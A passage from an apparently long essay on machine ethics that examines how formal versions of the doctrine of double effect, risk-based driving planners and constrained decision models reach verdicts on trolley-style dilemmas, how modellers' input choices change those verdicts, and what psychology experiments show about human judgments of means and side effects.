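| Risk of death to one victim | Weight of villain's right to life | Weight of leaving victim at risk | May the machine kill him? |
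|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.001 | 0.01 | yes |
| 0.05% | 58 | 0.0005 | no |
| 0.01% | 521 | 0.0001 | no |
| 0.0001% | about 45,400 | 0.000001 | no |

The villain has to reduce the risk to about one in a million before he regains half his ordinary right to life. But the weight of his right changes most steeply just below the cutoff, where lowering the risk from 0.1% to 0.0999% multiplies it by 58. No machine could estimate the danger from a gunman that precisely.

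With the 100-barrel gun, the victim would have survived 99 times out of 100, so a machine that followed this rule would usually kill someone who was not going to kill anyone. Some readers will accept that, since he chose to risk another person's life. The rule is harder to accept when there are many victims, because Sweeney adds their risks together. By his reckoning, a villain who exposes a million people to a one-in-a-billion chance of all dying together has reached the cutoff, so the machine may kill him even though almost certainly nobody else would have died. Proportionality in the doctrine of double effect also has to compare a certain death with a possible one, but it doesn't require weighing them at this ratio.

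The calculator's two levels create another problem. Putting someone's life "majorly" at risk is on the higher level, and putting it "minorly" at risk is on the lower. If a machine had to expose either one person to a major risk or ten million people to a minor one, it would expose the ten million, even if it were certain that many of them would die. Huemer found the same fault in a cutoff for each victim.

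### Planning under a moral rule

When outcomes are uncertain, engineers often express a rule as a limit on expected cost. *MoralityGym* (2026) gives the standard definition of this approach, the constrained Markov decision process. An ordinary Markov decision process describes the situations a machine can be in, the actions it can take, the probability of each result and the reward. The constrained version adds costs, and the machine must find the policy with the highest expected reward among those whose expected total cost stays within a limit. Suppose killing an innocent person has a cost of 1 and the limit is 0.1. Shooting either skier has an expected cost of 0.06 and shooting both has an expected cost of 0.12, so the marksman may shoot either one but not both. These verdicts are consistent, but they leave ten people to die, and a machine that takes risks early in its plan can take less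 risk later.

Makarova and Abbas (2025), in *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, write the constraint in a logic of obligation instead. Their agent pursues its mission, such as getting quickly from A to B, only in ways that satisfy the constraint, and their method finds a local optimum among those ways. Such a rule need not make a machine worse at its job. In the *Moral Rebel Agents* simulations where crossing a hazard took extra time, the agent with a rule against hazards completed 81% of its assigned rescues. An agent that considered only the assigned rescue completed 73%, because its shortcuts through hazards used up the time the victims had left.

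Kolker, Fraga Pereira and colleagues (2025) point out in *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* that the methods of Lindner and colleagues for checking plans, which include the double effect test, assume that the outcome of every action is certain. Their own planner evaluates the same uncertain plan under several moral theories. Their example is Hal, a diabetic who has lost his insulin and could take some from his neighbour Carla without permission. In the simplest version, if he waits, he has a 60% chance of dying in each of the two hours before his next delivery. If he takes Carla's insulin, both live with a probability of 60%, only Hal dies with 15%, only Carla dies with 15%, and both die with 10%. If each death counts as −10, stealing has an expected value of −5 and waiting has −8.4, so a utilitarian would steal.

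An absolute ban on theft forbids any plan with a nonzero chance of theft, so it rules out stealing and permits waiting. It was expected to forbid almost everything, and it permits waiting only because the model gives that plan a zero chance of theft. If the modeller added a one-in-a-billion chance that Hal would sleepwalk next door and take the insulin, the ban would forbid both plans.

When theories conflict and none has priority, the planner assesses each plan in hindsight from every possible ending. A plan is open to criticism under a theory at a given ending if another plan had a better ending and also looked better beforehand. The planner weights these criticisms by the probability of each ending and picks the plan with the lowest total. In a longer version of the story, in which Hal might be caught, it left Carla's insulin alone when her interests had priority over his. It chose a plan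 that involved stealing when his interests, hers and the absolute ban all ranked equally. The ban is therefore absolute in practice only if the modeller also ranks it first.

The same planner could consider a ban on using people, but it would need a way to test for means on every branch of the plan. Whoever built that test would have to decide how to treat a death that is a means on some branches and a side effect on others, as it is for the bystander who isn't sure about the track.

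### Sharing out risk on the road

A driverless car constantly changes how much danger the people around it are in. When it moves away from a lorry and towards a cyclist, its passengers become safer and the cyclist less safe. If the cyclist weren't there, the car could move over even more easily, so the danger to him is a side effect. The move therefore satisfies the condition on means, and the verdict depends on proportionality.

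A possible exception is a car whose brakes have failed and which might be able to stop before hitting a crowd only by ramming a smaller car with someone inside. The collision would be a means of saving the crowd, as in Footbridge. But there is little reason to design a planner for ordinary traffic to check whether a harm is a means or a side effect.

Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022), in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, designed a planner that generates many possible paths and calculates a risk for each road user on each path. Risk is the probability of a collision multiplied by the expected harm, on a scale from 0 to 1. The harm depends on speed, mass, angle and point of impact, with coefficients fitted to US crash data, and ignores age and gender. The planner sets aside paths that exceed a maximum acceptable risk if it has a better alternative,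 then compares the rest by comfort, progress and this risk cost:

*J* = *w*<sub>B</sub>*J*<sub>B</sub> + *w*<sub>E</sub>*J*<sub>E</sub> + *w*<sub>M</sub>*J*<sub>M</sub> − *w*<sub>B</sub>*J*<sub>R</sub>

*J*<sub>B</sub> is the average risk, *J*<sub>E</sub> the average difference in risk between pairs of people, and *J*<sub>M</sub> a measure of the worst possible harm, however unlikely. *J*<sub>R</sub> reduces the weight of risks to people who are responsible for them. (The printed equation repeats *J*<sub>B</sub> in the last term, which would cancel the first, but the explanation makes clear that it should be *J*<sub>R</sub>.)

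Suppose one path gives the passenger a risk of 0.01 and a cyclist 0.03, and another gives them 0.025 and 0.02. The worst possible harm is the same on both, and nobody is to blame. With equal weights of 1, the first path scores 0.02 for average risk and 0.02 for inequality, a total of 0.04. The second scores 0.0225 and 0.005, a total of 0.0275. On risk alone, the planner chooses the second path, although its average risk is higher, because it divides the risk more evenly.

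Geisslinger and colleagues ran the planner with equal weights in 2,000 simulated scenarios, alongside a selfish planner that protected only its own car and a standard one that ignored risk. Among the 100 highest risks for each group, the equal-weight planner put people outside the car, especially pedestrians and cyclists, in much less danger than the selfish planner did, while the car's own risk was similar. The difference was smaller in actual crashes, where the two planners did similar total harm to pedestrians and cyclists, but there were few crashes to compare. The researchers did not test the responsibility term, because the simulated road users could not react to the car.

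That term could also bring back the idea of a means. Geisslinger and colleagues defend it partly as a way to discourage pedestrians from running out in front of cars they know will stop. Giving a reckless pedestrian less protection puts him in extra danger. That danger starts to look like a means if it serves to influence other people, but not if the only reason for it is that he should bear more of a risk he created.

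In *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics*, Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026) criticise the 2022 planner for estimating risk only from the car's point of view. A lorry driver and a cyclist face different harm from the same collision, and someone with the car in a blind spot cannot predict what it will do. Their planner averages the car's own risk with the risk as it would appear to everyone else, and balances the result against travel time. In 683 simulated scenarios, it reduced the risk to each other road user by 8.4% to 22.3% compared with an egoistic planner, while increasing the car's risk by 7.5% to 8.7%. A purely altruistic planner produced the most total risk because it shifted so much of it onto the car. These figures do not measure whether the risk was divided fairly, and the doctrine offers little help in judging that. Sven Ove Hansson's principle, quoted in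 the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, fits the question better. Under it, exposing someone to a risk is acceptable only as part of an equitable system of risk-taking that works to her advantage.

### Whether trolley cases mislead

Geisslinger and colleagues follow a European Commission expert group in treating dilemmas as a limiting case of risk management. On this view, engineers should ask how much risk each person bears in ordinary driving, and stories in which someone is certain to die distract them from that question. The encyclopedia also cautions that principles drawn from cases of certainty are often hard to extend to uncertain ones, and the case of the two skiers is an example.

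The Moral Machine experiment asked millions of people online whom a car with failed brakes should hit. Wright (2022), in *Rightful Machines*, calls their preferences "at best irrelevant" to what the car should do. Many respondents, for instance, preferred to spare people of higher status, which fails to respect people as equals.

But Wright still uses trolley cases to work out which duties conflict. In Footbridge, the man has a legal right not to be killed to help others, while the duty to save the five is only ethical, so the law takes priority. A trolley driver, however, has a legal duty to drive safely, and whichever way he steers, he breaks that duty to somebody. Wright thinks a public authority should settle such conflicts, with minimising violations as a fallback. This is directly relevant to driverless cars, because the car is the driver, not a bystander.

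Trolley cases can also reveal what a planner leaves out. Suppose Geisslinger and colleagues' car will certainly kill five blameless pedestrians unless it swerves and kills one. Staying on course gives an average risk of 5/6 and swerving gives 1/6, while the inequality term is 1/3 and the worst harm is 1 either way, so the car swerves. Now suppose it can stop only by ramming the small car and killing the person inside. The numbers are the same, so it rams the small car. The evaluation on two thousand realistic scenarios did not reveal this because it measured how much risk each group bore, not whether a collision served the car's plan. To make the planner treat the two cases differently, an engineer would have to add a term for using someone as a means, and then decide how much a 1% chance of doing so should count, which the trolley cases cannot determine.

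## How the modeller's choices change the verdict

An engineer who adds a term to a risk planner for using people must decide what the term covers and how much weight to give it. Every moral calculus requires such decisions, and Bonnemains, Saurel and Tessier (2018), in *Embedded ethics*, are unusually open about theirs. They formalize the doctrine of double effect alongside a utilitarian and a duty-based framework, apply all three to a dilemma about a military drone, and then discuss where their own opinions influenced the work.

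### Three rules and a double rejection

Their model describes a situation as a list of facts, each with two opposite values, such as "the five are alive" and "the five are dead". A decision leads to an event, and the event changes some of the facts. The modeller marks the resulting facts as positive or negative. A decision is acceptable under the doctrine if it meets three rules:

- the decision is good or neutral in itself;
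- no negative fact is an end, or a means to a positive fact;
- the negative facts are in proportion to the positive ones.

The researchers assume that nobody designs the machine to want harm for its own sake, so in practice the second rule only checks whether the harm is a means. They write "p is a way to obtain q" as p ⊢ F q, where F is the temporal logic operator for "eventually". Read as pure logic, the formula would also hold in Switch, because the five survive in every future in which the workman dies. The symbol ⊢ therefore has to stand for causation, and the modeller decides where it applies, whereas HERA computes its causal claims from equations.

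In Footbridge, Bonnemains and colleagues label the push as bad, so it breaks the first rule. It breaks the second because the man's death is the means of saving the five. It meets the third because they take one death to be proportionate to five lives. Doing nothing meets the first two rules because it is neutral and uses nobody. But the model treats it as a decision with its own effects, one good (the man lives) and one bad (the five die). Five deaths are out of proportion to one life, so doing nothing breaks the third rule and the model rejects both options.

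The doctrine as philosophers usually state it permits the bystander to stay still, because she causes no harm that would need a justification. The same step has a different result in Switch, which the team worked through in an earlier paper, *How ethical frameworks answer to ethical dilemmas*. Turning the trolley is acceptable there and doing nothing isn't, so an act that the doctrine merely permits becomes the only acceptable one. In Loop, every option would be unacceptable, and doing nothing would break more rules than acting. If the bystander does nothing, the bodies of the five stop the trolley before it reaches the workman, so their deaths are a means to his survival and are also out of proportion to it. If she turns the trolley, she uses his death as a means.

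A machine in that position still has to decide what to do. Bonnemains and colleagues conclude that no single framework is enough and that a machine should apply several, but they don't say how it should combine the verdicts.

### The drone dilemma

The researchers invented their main case. A drone is on its way to destroy an enemy missile launcher that is going to attack an allied ammunition factory. Before the drone arrives, the launcher fires a missile at a supply shed with civilians close by. The drone can fly into the missile's path, which would save the civilians but destroy the drone and leave the factory exposed. Or it can carry on and destroy the launcher, in which case the factory is safe but the missile harms the civilians.

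The modellers label both decisions good, so the verdict depends on the other two rules. To apply the third rule, they first state which individual harms are proportionate to which individual goods. Losing the drone, failing the mission and exposing the factory are each proportionate to keeping the civilians safe. Harm to the civilians is proportionate to keeping the factory safe, but not to keeping the drone intact.

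They then offer two criteria for comparing whole sets of facts. EachForOne requires every harm to be proportionate to at least one of the goods. OneForEach requires every good to have at least one harm proportionate to it.

| Decision | Harm as a means | Proportion under EachForOne | Proportion under OneForEach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block the missile | yes, losing the drone saves the civilians | met | met |
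| Destroy the launcher | no | met, because of the factory | not met, because of the drone |

The doctrine therefore forbids the drone from blocking the missile under either criterion. Under EachForOne, it allows the drone to let the civilians come to harm; under OneForEach, it forbids this. The duty-based framework permits both decisions. Under the utilitarian framework, blocking the missile is the better choice, provided the modeller ranks human lives above goods.

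Bonnemains and colleagues' rankings seem inconsistent. They rank any fact about people above any fact about property when they apply utilitarianism, but treat harm to an unstated number of civilians as proportionate to the safety of a factory when they apply the doctrine. If they had used the utilitarian ranking for the doctrine too, destroying the launcher would fail under both criteria and the drone would have no acceptable option.

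OneForEach also has the perverse consequence that a decision can become acceptable because it does slightly more damage. Destroying the launcher fails because one of its benefits, an intact drone, is too small to justify harming civilians. If the explosion also broke a window in an empty hut, the decision would pass. The broken window is proportionate to an intact drone, to a completed mission and to a safe factory, so every good would have a harm that is proportionate to it.

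The earlier paper contains a milder case of this. If Sam steals a sweet, he will feel guilty and be punished. He thinks the sweet is worth the guilt but not the punishment. OneForEach permits the theft because one of the harms, the guilt, is proportionate to the sweet. EachForOne forbids it, so it seems the better reading of proportionality, but it lets a single good justify any number of separate harms.

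Between single facts, a harm is proportionate to a good if its importance is "lower than or close to" the good's. The modellers assume that if A is proportionate to B and B to C, then A is proportionate to C. This is safe only if "close" means "equal", because small differences can add up. If 1,001 deaths are close in importance to 1,000, and 1,002 to 1,001, a long enough chain makes a million deaths proportionate to saving a thousand people.

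### When the harm falls on the agent

Bonnemains and colleagues were unhappy that the doctrine forbids the drone to sacrifice itself, and asked whether people shouldn't expect a machine to do so when lives are at stake. But the doctrine is about harm to people, and the drone is a piece of equipment. Someone who smashes a window to get a child out of a burning house uses the damage as a means, and the doctrine does not forbid it. If the modeller stops counting the loss of the drone as a negative fact, blocking the missile meets all three rules under both criteria.

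This doesn't help a soldier who shields others with his own body. *On Quantified Modal Theorem Proving for Modeling Ethics* (Govindarajulu, Bringsjord and Peveler, 2019) gives a version of the doctrine with an exception for such cases, which the group had formalised earlier. Bad effects may be a means to good ones only if the agent knows that they are confined to itself. This knowledge must be *de se*, meaning that the agent must recognise itself as the one affected. A drone might know that unit 7 will be destroyed without knowing that it is unit 7, and the exception should apply only if it knows both. The simplified logic for which the paper sketches a proof method leaves out *de se* beliefs, so it cannot yet state the exception.

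Taken literally, the exception doesn't cover the drone dilemma either. Blocking the missile leaves the factory exposed, so the bad effects aren't confined to the drone. The modeller would have to read the clause as applying only to the harm that serves as a means. That seems to be the intended reading, since almost anyone who dies for others leaves somebody worse off.

Two other conditions of the new version can still forbid self-sacrifice. First, the agent must not intend any bad effect. Berreby and colleagues treat every means as intended, so on their view a soldier who uses his own death as a means also intends it, and this condition would still rule out his sacrifice despite the exception. Second, the agent must believe that the net benefit exceeds some positive amount. If all lives count equally, a mother who dies to save her only child produces a net benefit of zero, so the doctrine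 still forbids her sacrifice.

### Changing one input at a time

The drone dilemma shows how the method of comparing sets affects the verdict. The modeller can test the other inputs the same way, by changing one and keeping the rest fixed.

A model's verdict can depend on whether the modeller labels an act as bad in itself. Berreby and colleagues hold that pushing someone off a bridge is wrong, but that pushing in itself is not, unlike stealing or lying. Bonnemains and colleagues label the push as bad. This disagreement doesn't change the verdict in Footbridge, because both models also forbid the push for using the man's death. It would matter in Switch, where nothing else counts against turning the trolley. A modeller who thought it wrong in itself to steer a trolley at someone could make the model reject the turn by changing one word.

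Berreby and colleagues' program uses a list of rights to class an act as good or bad. The direct effect of the push is that the man is on the track, which violates none of the listed rights. If the modeller adds a right to stay where one is, the program will class the push as bad, so the verdict depends on which rights the modeller lists. Lindner and colleagues make a similar choice explicit in their example of a care robot that lies to get an old man to exercise. The modeller can give the value −1 to the lie itself or to the false belief it produces. HERA forbids the lie in both cases, under its condition on acts in the first and its condition on means in the second. It permits the lie only if the modeller gives both a value of zero.

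**How the facts are grouped.** Bonnemains and colleagues record the deaths of the five as a single fact. A modeller could instead record five facts, one for each person. The model treats all lives as equal, so each death is presumably proportionate to the survival of the man on the footbridge. Every harm then has a matching good, and doing nothing passes under both criteria. The double rejection in Footbridge disappears, even though the scenario is the same.

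The way the modeller groups deaths can also make the model too lenient. In a version of Switch with six people on the side track and five on the main one, a modeller who counts any extra death as too many will judge "six people dead" out of proportion to "five people alive", so turning the trolley is unacceptable. But if the modeller lists the six deaths separately, each is proportionate to five lives, and turning the trolley is acceptable, as it would be even with six hundred people on the side track.

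The verdict can depend on how finely the modeller divides events. Berreby and colleagues' program forbids the push in Footbridge because one bad event, the collision, both kills the man and saves the five. A modeller could instead treat the collision, which stops the trolley, and the man's death a moment later as two events. Because the collision then ends nothing that the program lists as a right, it isn't bad. The death is bad but prevents nothing, so the program permits the push.

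The models treat inaction differently. For Bonnemains and colleagues, doing nothing is a decision like any other. In HERA, refraining has no direct consequences, and the results table marks the doctrine as not applicable to it, though the discussion calls refraining permissible in Switch. Berreby and colleagues combine Switch and Footbridge in a single scenario and require the agent to choose exactly one action, pushing the man or turning the switch. Their program picks turning. Given Footbridge alone, it would find no solution, because pushing would be the only available action and is forbidden. The modeller would have to add waiting as an action, which the program would then permit.

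A related choice is which outcome to value at zero. HERA gives each death −1 and each survival +1, so turning the trolley to save five people scores 5 − 1 = 4. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord value survival at 0. With their values, turning the trolley scores −1 in HERA and has no positive consequence for the bystander to intend, so it fails two conditions and is forbidden. Their values work only in a calculus that compares acting with what would otherwise have happened.

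With five lives against one, turning the trolley is proportionate in every model. With one person on each track, the verdict depends on the model's threshold. Berreby and colleagues require the good to be at least equal to the harm, so their program permits the bystander to kill one stranger and save another. Bonnemains and colleagues' model would also permit it, because the two lives are equal in importance. HERA forbids it because the total must be above zero. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord's model, which has a threshold of 0.5, forbids it too.

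The effect of that threshold depends on the unit of value. In the simulation, turning the trolley saves two people on the main track and kills one other person, so the net benefit is 1 if each death is counted once, at −1. If each death counted −0.4 instead, the net benefit would be 0.4 and the bystander would no longer be permitted to turn the trolley, even though the same numbers of people would be saved and killed. Turning it would also be forbidden if the value stayed at −1 and the threshold rose to 1, because the benefit has to exceed the threshold.

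**The time horizon.** Govindarajulu and Bringsjord's sum gives a death a value of −1 at every moment up to the horizon H, so the total depends on how far ahead H is set. The figure of 1 assumes instead that a death counts once.

The total depends on how saved lives enter the formula. The formula covers facts that the action starts and facts that it ends, but turning a trolley doesn't end anyone's death, because nobody is dead yet. The natural fix is to compare the outcome with what would have happened otherwise, and the researchers simulated each case with and without the action. If the agent acts at moment 0 and each prevented death counts as a fact that the action ends, the total is (2 − 1) × H = H.

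Counting a death only from the moment it happens may be more sensible. The trolley moves one position per moment, so it would reach the two people on the main track at moments 4 and 5. If a man were pushed in front of it, it would hit him at moment 3. The person on the side track would die at moment 6, because the trolley leaves the main track at position 3 and then travels three more positions.

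| Horizon H | Deaths count at every moment, both cases | Deaths count once they happen, Switch | Deaths count once they happen, Footbridge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 0 | −1 |
| 4 | 4 | 1 | −1 |
| 5 | 5 | 3 | 0 |
| 6 | 6 | 4 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 8 | 5 |

With the published threshold of 0.5, the horizon makes no difference under the literal formula. Under the other reading, the bystander may turn the trolley only if the horizon is at least four moments, and the push becomes proportionate only at six, though the condition on means still forbids it. Any horizon long enough to include all the deaths gives the published verdicts. But if the threshold, γ, were raised to 6, turning the trolley would fail at a horizon of 6 and pass at 10 under both readings. Dividing each moment in two would roughly double the totals, which could also turn a fail into a pass.

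Govindarajulu and Bringsjord call the horizon a "knob" and write that turning it up gives stronger versions of the doctrine. This is true of the conditions on means and intention, which then have to hold at more moments. But in these cases a longer horizon makes the net benefit condition easier to meet. They also suggest that the horizon could be infinite. Any lasting net saving of life would then exceed every finite threshold, so the choice of threshold would make no difference. Counting each death once would avoid both problems.

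The table lists one change for each input. In the threshold and unit rows, each death counts once, and in the horizon row, deaths count from the moment they happen.

| Input | Option and model | Change | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label on the act | Pushing in Footbridge, Bonnemains and colleagues | from bad to neutral | still forbidden |
| Label on the act | Turning in Switch, Bonnemains and colleagues | from neutral to bad | permitted, then forbidden |
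| Facts listed | Destroying the launcher, OneForEach | add a broken window | forbidden, then permitted |
| Grouping of facts | Doing nothing in Footbridge, Bonnemains and colleagues | five deaths as five facts | forbidden, then permitted |
| Division of events | Pushing in Footbridge, Berreby and colleagues | separate the collision from the death | forbidden, then permitted |
| Status of inaction | Doing nothing in Footbridge, Berreby and colleagues | add waiting as an action | no answer, then permitted |
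| Zero point | Turning in Switch, HERA | survival worth 0 | permitted, then forbidden |
| Proportion of lives to goods | Destroying the launcher, EachForOne | civilians outrank the factory | permitted, then forbidden |
| Unit of value | Turning in Switch, Govindarajulu and Bringsjord | a death counts −0.4 | permitted, then forbidden |
| Threshold | Turning in Switch, Govindarajulu and Bringsjord | from 0.5 to 1 | permitted, then forbidden |
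| Horizon | Turning in Switch, Govindarajulu and Bringsjord | from 4 to 3 | permitted, then forbidden |

### Whether the verdict was decided in advance

A sceptic reading the table will say that whoever chose the labels, the grouping and the threshold had already decided whether the bystander may act, and that the program only repeated the decision in symbols. Berreby and colleagues made this complaint about earlier programs in which a programmer labelled killings as intentional, and they set out to shift the moral reasoning from the programmer to the program. But their own program still depends on someone's decision to treat a collision and a death as one event.

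Bonnemains and colleagues draw a more hopeful conclusion from much the same facts. They accept that their inputs are subjective, including the choice and calibration of the machine's sensors, but they think a formal model lets one identify that subjectivity and locate it more precisely. For example, two people arguing about the drone might never notice that they disagree about whether an intact drone needs a harm to match it, but they would find out if they had to fill in the model.

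The sceptic is right about some of the inputs. Most of the moral question in the drone dilemma is whether harm to civilians is proportionate to saving a factory, and the modellers assumed an answer. The calculation that follows cannot make that answer better founded. The modellers also say that nobody can define proportionality once and for all, because it depends on the situation. That is probably true, but it lets a modeller set the standard separately for each case and so reach any verdict they like.

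Modellers probably do not always get the verdict they want. Bonnemains and colleagues did not want the doctrine to forbid the drone's sacrifice. They chose plausible inputs one at a time, but the rules combined these into a prohibition, which the modellers then questioned in print. They were therefore not merely formalising a prior opinion. The result also raised the question of why the doctrine should treat damage to a machine like harm to a person.

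The broken window and the horizon are different again, because nobody has a moral opinion about whether to record five deaths as one fact or five, or about the length of a time step. The modeller can't have hidden a moral opinion in these choices, so if one of them changes the verdict, the formalism has a fault that can be repaired. An informal argument would probably not have revealed the fault, but a formal model reveals it only when someone changes the inputs. A reader who saw only the published results for the trolley simulation would have no reason to suspect that the horizon mattered.

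### Ways of disciplining the inputs

The most direct remedy is a sensitivity analysis, in which the modeller varies the inputs over a reasonable range and reports how often the verdict changes. Bonnemains and colleagues do this for one input by reporting results for the drone dilemma under both criteria. Berreby and colleagues swap the numbers of people on the two tracks and correctly find that turning the trolley becomes impermissible.

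Lindner and colleagues go further with an example from Stuart Armstrong. A robot can either bake people a cake or kill three of them, and it doesn't know which humans value. It considers four models, in which cakes and deaths are each good or bad, and initially gives each model a probability of 25%. The doctrine permits baking in the two models where cakes are good and killing in the two where deaths are good, so the robot is 50% confident that each act is permissible. It then sees someone praise a cake and someone condemn a death. If such reactions are right 80% of the time, its confidence rises to 80% for baking and falls to 20% for killing.

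One can read the final figures as a measure of how far the verdict depends on values. They don't measure how far it depends on the causal equations, which are the same in all four models, and Lindner and colleagues leave uncertainty about causes and intentions for later work. The robot's 20% confidence that killing three people is permissible also shows how much the result depends on the starting probabilities, which gave serious weight to the idea that deaths are good.

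Changing one input at a time, as in the table, can miss the effects of combinations. In Bonnemains and colleagues' version of Footbridge, the push is still forbidden if the modeller only relabels it as neutral. It is also still forbidden if the modeller only lists the collision as a neutral fact separate from the man's death, because the push remains bad in itself. If the modeller makes both changes, the push is no longer forbidden. Nine inputs with two settings each give 512 versions of a case. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord's program needed about two and a half seconds for Switch, so at that speed a computer could test them all in about 20 minutes. The modeller would also have to decide which settings are reasonable, which is harder.

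Another safeguard is to fix the inputs before anyone knows the verdict. Students do the opposite in *The Deathly Dilemma*, a teaching exercise from TPTP, a library of test problems for programs that prove theorems. They decide what a self-driving car should do in a series of accidents and write down their reasons. They then encode the scenarios and their moral principles as axioms, ask a theorem prover what the car should do, adjust the axioms and start again. This is a good way to find out what one thinks, and it resembles how Kamm revises her principles in response to counterexamples. But the students can't then cite the match between the axioms and their choices as evidence for the axioms, because they kept changing the axioms to produce it.

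Fitting weights to expert opinion raises the same difficulty. *Machine Ethics and Automated Vehicles* (2020) describes army-funded research on a tool to support commanders, in which a panel of experts rates a set of test cases and the developers adjust the weight of each kind of consequence until the output matches the panel's ratings. The match shows that some set of weights can reproduce the ratings for those cases. To test the weights, the developers would have to freeze them and try cases not used in the fitting, preferably ones where the doctrine and its rivals give different verdicts, such as Foot's hospital gas case.

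Anderson and colleagues proposed an "ethical Turing test" that could use such cases. As *A Fuzzy Approach to the Specification, Verification and Validation* (2025) describes it, the test compares the action a machine prefers in a dilemma with the one an ethicist would choose, and the machine passes if enough answers match. However, the ethicist reads a story, while the machine receives an encoding of it. If the person who wrote the encoding knew what ethicists tend to say about Footbridge, the test partly measures that knowledge. The same paper describes how Dennis and colleagues verified a robot's ethical reasoning with a model checker, a program that searches a system's possible behaviours. Such verification can show that a program follows its rules, but not whether a death should count as −1 or −0.4.

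*A Partially Synthesized Position on the Automation of Machine Ethics*, by Nallur, Dennis and colleagues, includes a proposal by Nallur that would take some choices away from the modeller. The machine stores the preferences of the people its decisions affect, and when ethical principles conflict, it follows the one those people said they preferred for that kind of case. His example is a robot that lets relatives visit an elderly resident by video. Carers may need to see into the bedroom and the resident may want privacy, so they agree beforehand which matters more and in what circumstances. The modeller can't adjust these recorded preferences to get a particular verdict. The preferences are less useful in the footbridge case, where the people affected include both the five and the man. They also determine only which principle to apply, not how to describe the facts.

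Researchers could test the descriptions by asking several people to encode the same prose case independently, then running the encodings through the same calculus. The published models offer a rough preview, since several teams have encoded Footbridge. All of these models forbid the push, so comparing only their verdicts would miss that they differ on whether pushing is wrong in itself, whether the collision or the death saves the five, and whether doing nothing is an option.

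The teams weren't independent either. Bonnemains and colleagues thank Berreby and colleagues for their way of formalising the doctrine, and everyone who encodes Footbridge knows which answer the doctrine is supposed to give. A fairer trial would use an unfamiliar case like the drone dilemma, hide the rules of the calculus from the people writing the descriptions, and compare each input as well as the verdicts. If competent modellers disagree about whether the drone's destruction is a harm, someone must resolve that before the calculus can determine what the drone may do.

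## What people and language models judge

Modellers usually count a calculus as successful if it permits turning the trolley in Switch and forbids the push in Footbridge. Those verdicts began as philosophers' opinions, but since the early 2000s psychologists have put the same cases to tens of thousands of other people. On average, people judge harm more harshly when it is a means than when it is a side effect. But the difference is much smaller than one would expect from Footbridge alone, and people's answers also depend on factors that are not part of the doctrine of double effect.

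### Experiments on means and side effects

*A Dissociation Between Moral Judgments and Justifications* (Hauser, Cushman and colleagues, 2007) reports how visitors to a website judged trolley cases between September 2003 and January 2004. Among 2,646 people, 89% said that a passenger may turn a runaway train away from five people and towards one, and 11% said that a man may shove a heavy bystander off a footbridge to stop the train. The gap appeared in every group large enough to test, whatever its members' religion, education or age.

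But Switch and Footbridge differ in several ways. In Footbridge, the agent touches the victim and puts him in the train's way instead of redirecting the train. The researchers therefore built a more closely matched pair from Loop, with the agent throwing a switch in both versions. In one, only the man on the looping track can stop the train, so his death is a means. In the other, a heavy object behind him stops it, so his death is a side effect. Of 2,612 people, 56% permitted throwing the switch in the first version and 72% in the second. That gap is 16 percentage points, compared with 78 between Switch and Footbridge.

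*The Role of Conscious Reasoning and Intuition in Moral Judgment* (Cushman, Young and Hauser, 2006) used a wider range of stories. In the study, 332 people rated harmful acts and omissions from 1 ("forbidden") to 7 ("obligatory"). Six pairs of stories differed only in whether the harm was a means or a side effect. In one version of a boxcar story, pulling a lever drops a man in front of the boxcar so that his body slows it. In the other, the lever diverts the boxcar and, as a side effect, drops a man in its new path. People rated the second act half a point higher. In all six pairs, they rated harm used as a means lower than harm as a side effect, as the doctrine predicts. The differences ranged from 0.15 to 0.70 standard deviations, and four of the six were no more than 0.25.

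People who distinguished between harm as a means and harm as a side effect could seldom explain why. When Cushman and colleagues asked participants to justify their judgements, 81% of the answers about acts and omissions gave a reason that would account for the difference, but only 32% of those about means and side effects did. Hauser and colleagues obtained 23 usable explanations from people who had judged the two cases in their Loop pair differently, and only three were adequate. A modeller who interviewed people about their principles would therefore probably miss this one. Cushman and Young (2011) found that the distinction also affects how people represent events in nonmoral terms, and that these representations help to produce the moral judgement. The pattern may therefore come from how people understand actions in general rather than from a special moral rule.

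The order of the three main cases seems to be the same almost everywhere. *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2020) reports answers that 70,000 visitors to the Moral Machine website gave between June 2017 and March 2019. Averaged across countries, 81% chose to sacrifice the one person in Switch, 72% in Loop and 51% in Footbridge, and the order was the same in every country. The paper gives an effect size of about 0.10 for the difference between Switch and Loop. (The usual formula gives about 0.21 for averages of 81% and 72%, which is still small.) A separate project, summarised in *Beyond Trolleyology* (2024), also found more support for the sacrifice in Switch than in Footbridge in all 45 countries it covered.

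The level of approval is much less stable. Half of Awad's participants would push the man, while a ninth of Hauser's thought it permissible. Awad and colleagues estimate that a third of their volunteers were young, college-educated men, and cite evidence that people born after 1990 accept such sacrifices more readily. Approval was also higher in countries where people can easily form new relationships, with a correlation of 0.67 for Switch. Awad and colleagues think the shared order of the cases reflects basic cognitive processes, but *Cross-cultural differences in resolving sacrificial dilemmas* (2025) objects that they offer no evidence for this.

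*The Means/Side-Effect Distinction in Moral Cognition* (Feltz and May, 2017) gives the best overall estimate of the effect. It combines 101 published and unpublished studies with 24,058 participants, and separates studies in which the agent touched the victim in the means case but not in the side-effect case from studies without that difference. The table gives the average effect, in standard deviations, for studies that used rating scales.

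| Design | All studies | With personal contact | Without personal contact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same people judge both cases | 0.57 | 0.71 | 0.24 |
| Different people judge each case | 0.87 | 0.99 | 0.41 |

In studies that asked for a yes or no and in which nobody touched the victim, the odds of approval were about 2.2 times as high when the harm was a side effect as when it was a means. That would raise approval from 56% to about 74%, which is close to Hauser's result for Loop.

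A single study can easily miss an effect of this size. Feltz and May compare four studies of the Loop pair. Two found gaps of 14 and 16 points. The other two found no gap, with approval at 89% for both versions in one study and 77% for both in the other. Feltz and May think these two studies were probably too small to detect the effect.

### Personal force

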